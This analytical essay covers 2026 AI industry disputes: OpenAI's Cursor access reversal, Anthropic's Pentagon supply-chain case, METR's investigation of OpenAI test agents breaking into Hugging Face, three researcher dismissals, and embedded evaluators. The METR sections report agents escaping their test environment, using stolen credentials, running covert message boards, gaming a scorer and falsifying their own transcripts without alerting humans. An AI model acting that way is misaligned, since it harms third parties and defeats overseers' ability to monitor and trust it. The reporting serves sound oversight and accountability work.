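Truell's figure suggests that Cursor was much less exposed than the printer who installed a press for a single publisher. Cursor already offered other companies' models. Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models would have lost built-in access, but they could still have connected the editor to their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices or used the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services.

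If OpenAI had feared misuse by the programmers, it would have had little reason to let the same people use the same models in the same editor. This exception makes more sense if OpenAI did not want SpaceX as the account holder. A programmer with a personal account is OpenAI's own customer, whom OpenAI can identify and suspend.

### What happened on 12 November

OpenAI extended Cursor's access on the day of the deadline, without setting a new one. On 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in the editor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build two days earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold.

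OpenAI said that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams had made it possible. It described neither the protections nor the progress. The companies disclosed no financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Protecting outputs would at least address distillation, the violation Musk had admitted.

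OpenAI does not seem to have broken any commitment to Cursor. Truell said he had trusted OpenAI to be neutral, but he did not say OpenAI had promised it. OpenAI used a right the contract gave it, gave the full notice, and never cut the service. Cursor stayed on new, undisclosed terms. Its users still spent 96 days not knowing whether the models would remain, and that kind of uncertainty leads a business to design its product around a different supplier.

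### Safety or business

The reasons OpenAI gave in August mostly concerned broken contracts, not danger to the public. Distillation harms the company commercially because a rival benefits cheaply from its research. It can also be a safety problem if the rival's copy has the original model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, but OpenAI did not make that argument in its notice.

Commentators also suggested business reasons for OpenAI's notice and its reversal. The market-research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued in September that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI made the December agreement because it wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product that had just cost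 it $60 billion. SpaceX might also hope to sell OpenAI space in its data centres, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relayed these explanations but stressed that nothing confirmed them.

Musk's companies had the same record in December as in August, so that record cannot explain why OpenAI changed its mind. Either the new protections made it less important to trust SpaceX, or the business became more attractive. The notice may also have been a way to get better terms, since SpaceX accepted tighter protections about three months later. Outsiders could judge how much the protections had to do with safety if OpenAI published them. Until then, the commercial explanation is at least as plausible as the one OpenAI gave.

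### The limits Anthropic would not drop

In Anthropic's case, the customer, the US Defense Department, wanted to change the terms. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude in classified systems. Its contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera as reporting that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

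The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic thinks today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, and worries about the effect of AI surveillance on civil life.

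The department answered that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. This concern is reasonable, because elected governments normally decide how their armed forces fight, and a commander who depends on a tool needs to know that it will work. But a customer that disagrees with a seller's terms can buy something else, and the department went much further than that.

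The two sides also describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Accounts of the court cases mention only surveillance and autonomous weapons. Michael may have been referring to other clauses, or interpreting those two limits very broadly. A ban on all weapons development would exclude a large part of the department's work, far more than a ban on fully autonomous weapons would.

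### The government's measures

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and ordered military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Days earlier, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the judge in one of the resulting lawsuits found these positions contradictory, because the proposal treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a threat.

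Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after he announced the result. The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, winning one and losing the other.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | A section of the code governing military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
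| Judges' main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | Claude's built-in limits could make it unreliable, whatever Anthropic's motives |
| Effect | Blocked the broad measures against Anthropic | Lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

Judge Rita Lin had temporarily blocked the broad measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. According to the law firm's summary in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she relied partly on an internal department memorandum that gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. She also found that the department had given the company no chance to respond before blacklisting it. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier but objected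 to the sweeping penalties it had added.

The appeals court in Washington applied a different law and reached a different result. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. Since a supplier could be a risk under this law without any bad motive, the majority said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions.

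Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction makes sense for safety, because a customer can plan around a limit stated in the contract by using another model for the excluded work, which it cannot do with a hidden defect. The majority's concern still has some force, because the two sides disagreed about what the contract allowed, and Claude might refuse a task mid-operation that the department thought it had paid for.

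On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet, so the Defense Department can still exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors'.

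### Who can enforce a limit on use

Lin also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the models it had deployed in national security systems. That undermined the government's claim that the company could interfere with them after delivery. It also suggests that Anthropic could do little to check how the department used Claude, and had to rely on officials to respect the two limits.

A developer in that position can train the model to refuse certain tasks. According to the appeals court, Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it does not want done. A built-in refusal works even when the developer cannot see the user, so it protects the public better than a contract clause. But the customer then has to trust the developer's choices, and the majority treated that as the risk. Anthropic could have reassured the department by relying on the contract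 alone, but then it would have had only the department's word that nobody was crossing the limits.

OpenAI was in a stronger position with SpaceX. It runs its models on servers it controls or through large cloud companies, so it can watch for misuse and close an account. This may be one reason OpenAI and SpaceX could reach an agreement while Anthropic and the department could not. Another may be that SpaceX, as far as is known, did not ask OpenAI to permit a use that OpenAI's terms ruled out.

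### Losing a partner by keeping a commitment

Anthropic's limits on the Defense Department's use of Claude were also a commitment to everyone else that it would not supply Claude for those purposes. Anthropic lost the department as a customer because it kept that commitment. If OpenAI had switched off Cursor's access in September, before the notice period ended, and Cursor had left, OpenAI would have lost a partner because it broke a commitment. Simply counting departures would not distinguish the two cases, though other partners should draw opposite lessons from them.

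When a developer breaks a promise, other partners have reason to lower *p*, their estimate of the chance that it will keep its word to them. They have reason to raise *p* if the developer keeps to a limit it has stated, at least for its other stated limits. Keeping to a limit may also put off customers that expect to need exceptions, because a company willing to lose a government customer over its terms will probably enforce them against smaller buyers too.

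How much *p* should rise depends on what keeping the commitment cost. When Anthropic first refused, it was risking a contract worth up to $200 million. The designation added losses that Anthropic estimates in the billions, and it still kept the limits. No court has confirmed that estimate, and Anthropic has a reason to estimate high because it is suing over the harm. It could also afford to hold out, having raised $81.3 billion in its November public share offering. Even so, keeping a limit under this much pressure is better evidence than only publishing a pledge.

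Commercial interest explains little of Anthropic's refusal, unless the company expected its reputation for sticking to its limits to be worth more than the military business. Practical need seems to explain some of the government's behaviour. According to CNBC, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The government kept discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Commerce Department's testing institute maintained its agreement with the company. Lin took these dealings as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

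Anthropic's limits kept Claude from being used in the ways that worried the company, but the department can still buy from a developer that accepts all lawful purposes. A developer that has watched the dispute may accept them sooner. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, warned the appeals court of this in October. They wrote that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were arguing for one side, and they did not need to show that any developer had already weakened a safeguard to avoid a designation. If one does, the public may never hear about it, because a developer that agrees to the department's terms from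 the start has no dispute to take to court.

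## The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators who work inside a company need its permission and also help from its employees, who can explain what the records mean and which ones are missing. OpenAI gave METR this help in the summer of 2026. In the autumn it dismissed METR's main technical contact and two of his colleagues.

METR was there because, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

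### Why OpenAI let outsiders investigate

OpenAI asked CrowdStrike, a security company, to help check what the agents had done on both companies' networks. It asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to assess how the agents had behaved. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that this assessment would inform its own technical report and that the two groups would publish the terms of their work along with their findings.

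OpenAI probably also wanted an outside account, since few readers would trust a company's report on its own failure. METR had published a proposal for such investigations the day before. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to establish what the agents had done and trace the causes back to their training, which could take weeks or months. METR added that a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

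OpenAI agreed to a narrow investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, which proved useful, although a sceptic might see it as an invitation to blame the test. The test's creators estimate that agents cannot break into 30–40% of its target programs in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

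METR agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced it, or how much worse the agents might have behaved in other circumstances. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and events before 26 June or after 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI explained that the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the software involved and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for the attack on Hugging Face, but they prevented METR from examining most of the attack on OpenAI.

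Only OpenAI has publicly explained how training contributed to the incident. Its report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a training run in which agents cheated in complex ways more and more often, and training then reinforced the cheating. METR could not confirm this account. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication, while OpenAI read successive drafts of METR's report.

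### Two days that became six

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood began work at OpenAI's offices on the evening of 29 July, expecting to stay two days. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Their main evidence was transcripts of what each agent did and how it reasoned.

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Share of the agents' relevant activity |
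|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90%, by METR's estimate |

OpenAI had picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the first visit, METR proposed a more complete set but offered to publish with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because the larger set would take much longer to assemble.

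On the second visit, METR tested how much was missing from its transcripts. It took 15 messages about the attack from the agents' message board and could find only three of the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and confirmed that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI could still have published then with a note about the gaps, but instead it used a simple search that METR could check to collect about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

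On its third visit, METR learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making the record show one command while they ran another. It found such fakes in at least 96 transcripts, and all of them appeared to be small experiments. If OpenAI had not let the investigators return after the planned two days, METR could not have told the public about this or anything else it found later.

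METR could read the transcripts because it had agreed to let OpenAI control which non-public parts METR published. Others got much less access. On 10 August a US congressman asked OpenAI for logs of the incidents, and in a follow-up letter on 2 September he complained that the company had failed to release them (Casar, 2026).

### What the investigators could not check

All the transcripts included the agents' raw chain of thought, and nine OpenAI researchers answered METR's questions in some depth. But three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading.

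METR therefore handed most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. METR checked samples but had to accept much of the rest without checking it. It ran 12 searches of the whole collection for particular kinds of behaviour, but had little time to read the results of three.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. Mother Jones quoted Greenblatt as writing afterwards that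 the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Some gaps would have remained even with more reading time. METR could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. Restricting access was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented METR from running the model again with one condition changed to see what had prompted the behaviour. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, though it thought this unlikely. It did not learn why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

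### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI had done so, and that METR and Redwood had also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing a developer's confidential information without consent, so this kind of control was not unique to the inquiry.

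METR disclosed much of what OpenAI removed from its report. The private version quoted the agents' chain of thought more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also removed details of how often the agents' computers had crashed and restarted, and of how it had trained and used the main model. METR judged the crash details immaterial but did not say whether the training details were. At the front of the report, it wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the missing information about training matters.

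Readers can tell even less about the edits to tone and emphasis, because METR published only the final text, after four rounds of comments from OpenAI. It had published both versions of its May review of Anthropic. METR stood by its substantive claims, but acknowledged that it had not wanted to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

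OpenAI does not appear to have softened the published findings much. In July the company had described its agents as determined to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. An AI classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while roughly 30 were looking for solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check this classification carefully. METR also reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that none had alerted a human.

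Some readers still did not consider the work independent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one argued that METR's future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that American crash investigators have. Another was glad to have something besides OpenAI's own account. Both had a point. METR admitted that concern for its relationship with developers had shaped its choices, which is hard to reconcile with independence as Adan and colleagues define it. But its report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's also quoted the agents' reasoning at length, while *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, complained that OpenAI's contained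 almost none.

### The three dismissals

In September OpenAI's security staff called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The security staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later, around the start of October.

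Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* pointed out that each of them described a different explanation for their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

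Wang gave an explanation unrelated to METR. In a post quoted by Financial Express, she wrote that OpenAI told her she had opened an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked its IT staff to remove that access, and that she had told the executive as soon as she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures or leaking to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that Korbak had believed he was following OpenAI's policies, which the company was still working out during the Hugging Face inquiry. They also wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

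Korbak believed that OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI had recently changed its models' design so that they can do more thinking before each piece of the chain of thought. As a result, less of their reasoning may appear in readable text. Balesni's job included working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

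OpenAI rejected this. In a note of 9 October, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They added that an internal investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

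### What neither side has proved

OpenAI has published no evidence for its account and has not identified the information or the further breach of trust. It may have good reasons for its silence, since companies rarely discuss individual dismissals, and describing a leaked design could expose it further. If an employee did send model designs to an outsider in messages that then disappeared, OpenAI could not find out how much information had left the company, and it could reasonably stop trusting that person whatever the motive.

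The researchers have shown that they raised safety concerns and that OpenAI later fired them, but not that it fired them for raising those concerns. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but that does not establish what he was allowed to tell it or which channels he could use. Many people set messages to disappear out of habit, so the setting is weak evidence of wrongdoing, but it also deleted messages that might have disproved it. Wang does not dispute that she opened the email, but she disputes that doing so was a reason to fire her.

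Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers who worked closely with METR in an emergency may have broken a rule that nobody was enforcing at the time, and OpenAI may have been more willing to enforce it against outspoken critics. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the three researchers describe them as unsettled. OpenAI could narrow that disagreement by publishing the rules that applied in August, without discussing any individual. METR knows what Korbak told it but declined to comment to NPR. METR signed a new agreement with OpenAI the following month.

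Outsiders who doubted OpenAI often pointed to its history. In April 2024 it reportedly dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner has since claimed that the leak was a pretext and that he had angered the company by taking security concerns to its board. This dispute explains the suspicion but is poor evidence about what happened in 2026.

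### Whether staff will still talk to evaluators

METR's August report relied on employees who were willing to talk. Several of the researchers METR interviewed said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had acknowledged this in a public talk, but the activity fell outside the dates agreed for METR's investigation, and METR mentioned the interviews in a footnote. An employee who fears dismissal will probably answer the questions asked without volunteering anything more.

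The formula from the first section shows that a small risk of punishment can be enough to keep an employee quiet. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an employee gains 1 from telling an evaluator about a problem, loses 20 if fired for it, and gives up nothing up front. They should speak only if they are more than 20/21, or about 95%, sure that the company will not punish them, so a 10% chance of punishment is enough reason to keep quiet.

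OpenAI's assurances can do little to raise that estimate. Understanding AI argued that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so remaining staff cannot tell from a denial whether the stated reason for the dismissals is the real one. Employees who want to be safe will then avoid everything the three researchers did, including what OpenAI says it supports.

There is little evidence that this has happened. The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, but they are parties to the dispute and did not say how many colleagues they meant. The newsletter writer thezvi collected similar warnings from two former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, and noted that current staff had not commented. Their silence could reflect fear, but they may also agree with their employer or not want to discuss colleagues in public. No evaluator has reported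 that OpenAI's staff became less forthcoming.

Before the dismissals, OpenAI had evidently tolerated considerable public criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he could say so. OpenAI can cite this as proof that it does not punish dissent, though his supporters can reply that it dismissed him anyway. But posting an opinion carries a different risk from giving an evaluator internal information, and employees' willingness to share information matters more to an investigation like METR's.

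OpenAI's reply dealt more fully with opinions. Its research leaders wrote that they encouraged "spirited and highly critical" debate and would be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They also wrote that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations, and that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A separate memo to staff expressed strong agreement with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping the promise to bring evaluators inside the company.

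The researchers' most specific fear, that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, did not come true. Later in October the company disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems from inside, and in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors.

The three had also asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The note of 9 October did not do that. Anthropic came closer six days later, when it announced its own agreement with METR and told staff that they should share information with the evaluators, except for categories such as the design of its models. Under a rule like that, Korbak and Balesni would have known which subjects to avoid, though it could not have established whether they had discussed them.

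## Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR 33 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In that time it first chose a business partner for the job and, according to two people familiar with the talks, tried to keep strict control over what evaluators could publish.

### The September pledge

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Companies that agreed to slow down would want proof that their rivals were doing the same, and Amodei proposed embedded evaluators to provide it. Each company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during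 and after training. Amodei named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for anyone else.

An embedded team could find out things that METR's earlier reviews could not. A reader of Anthropic's risk report can judge whether its argument is sound, but an evaluator inside the company can also check whether the monitoring the report describes was running on a given day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

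The pledge covered publication too. According to Reuters, Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

As with other public pledges, breaking this one would mainly hurt Anthropic's reputation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way Anthropic benefits from that reputation. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic gains from having evaluators even if none ever threatens to leave. But a recruit is much more likely to know that Anthropic has evaluators than to know what the evaluators' contracts let them publish, so this benefit may do little to keep the terms generous.

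### Accenture and its joint business

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

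Accenture already had a stake in Anthropic's success. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine.

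Accenture has conflicting interests. Its own programmers use Claude Code, so it has reason to want to know about dangerous faults. But the joint group presumably earns money when other businesses adopt Claude, and a damning evaluation could cost it sales.

Anthropic said that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI would help it evaluate the models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work itself because it was urgent, but thought the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. That concession answers the complaint about payment but not the one about commercial ties, because Accenture would still have its joint business with Anthropic even if a government fund paid Faculty's fees.

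According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic's deal with Accenture was not exclusive on either side, and Anthropic expected developers eventually to work with several evaluators at once. Anthropic was already talking to METR, which would use its own money.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR can take a researcher with a personal conflict off a project, but changing the people on Accenture's team would not help because Accenture as a whole profits from the joint business.

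The September announcement did not settle what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Ordinary testing continued under the old terms. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. It disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. The tests covered only whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR warned that it had not assessed the model's alignment.

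### The talks over what evaluators could publish

On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer could carry its secrets to another.

Negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, or barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either precaution would reduce the risk of leaks but would weaken the evaluation somewhat. An employee will say less about a manager's mistakes if a colleague is sitting in, and METR was asking for private interviews with staff that same week. Limiting each evaluator to one company at a time would make it harder to repeat METR's four-company assessment, and few groups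 have the skills to do this work.

No precaution against leaks fully solves the problem, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, Tomek Korbak feared that a design change would hide more of the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Evaluators need to know at least that the change was made, even though details of how it works would interest a rival.

By 8 October, five days before Reuters published its story, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on, according to one of Reuters' sources. Neither the source nor Anthropic has publicly explained what changed. The published story cannot have caused the change, though Anthropic may have known by then that reporters were asking.

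Anthropic told Reuters that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it already knew that they decide on their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learned how its models worked and the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

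Neither answer contradicts the sources outright. Anthropic objected that the description did not fit all of its talks, which left open that it fitted some. OpenAI denied wanting one kind of control, but METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident shows how much influence a developer can have without a veto, through redactions and several rounds of comments on tone.

Anthropic's description of how it dealt with familiar evaluators also did not yet apply to all of them. The review that Jurkovic and colleagues published a week later still fell under the older terms, which gave the company a veto. Anthropic may have accurately described what it was offering in October, but the older terms support what Reuters' sources said about where the negotiations had started.

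### What METR agreed with Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains why the company wanted outside evaluators to see more than the public does. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see much of this material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

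CNA reported that the agreement gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. As part of the arrangement, Anthropic also instructs its staff to share information with METR and, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, to treat the team like colleagues who work on alignment risks.

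The embedded evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The first two exclusions are easy to defend. Customers gave Anthropic their data on the understanding that it would stay private, and a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders may lose the right to withhold that advice in court.

The exclusion of model architecture is harder to judge. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic, Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the question is important enough. But if Anthropic made a design change like the one Korbak described, METR would have to know to ask about it and then get Anthropic's permission to see it.

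The terms give METR more freedom to publish than it is known to have had in any other work inside a developer. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing material. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR telling Reuters that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of the work.

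METR's right to complain publicly about a redaction deters Anthropic from removing a fact only if the complaint would damage trust in Anthropic more than the fact would. As an illustration, if a complaint would reduce trust by 2 points and publishing an awkward fact would reduce it by 1, Anthropic does better to leave the fact in. If publishing the fact would reduce trust by 5, Anthropic does better to remove it and accept the complaint. Readers would then know that something was missing but not how serious it was, and the most damaging facts are the most likely to stay hidden. How well readers are protected therefore depends on how narrow the agreed categories for redaction are, and no complete list of them seems to be public.

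In return, METR's team accepted binding agreements and works separately from its colleagues. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six see. METR was used to working this way. METR (2026) described a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a closed group inside METR can open. The policy also limits the damage a dishonest employee could do. These restrictions address the companies' fear of leaks, which is a particular concern because METR also works with OpenAI, but they prevent most of METR's experts from checking the team's conclusions against the evidence before publication.

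### The three tiers

Anthropic is giving other evaluators less. It is sorting them into three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | Who controls publication | Known members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow topics | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | Evaluators, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly | None named in news reports |
| Highest | Roughly what an employee can | Much the same as in the middle tier | METR |

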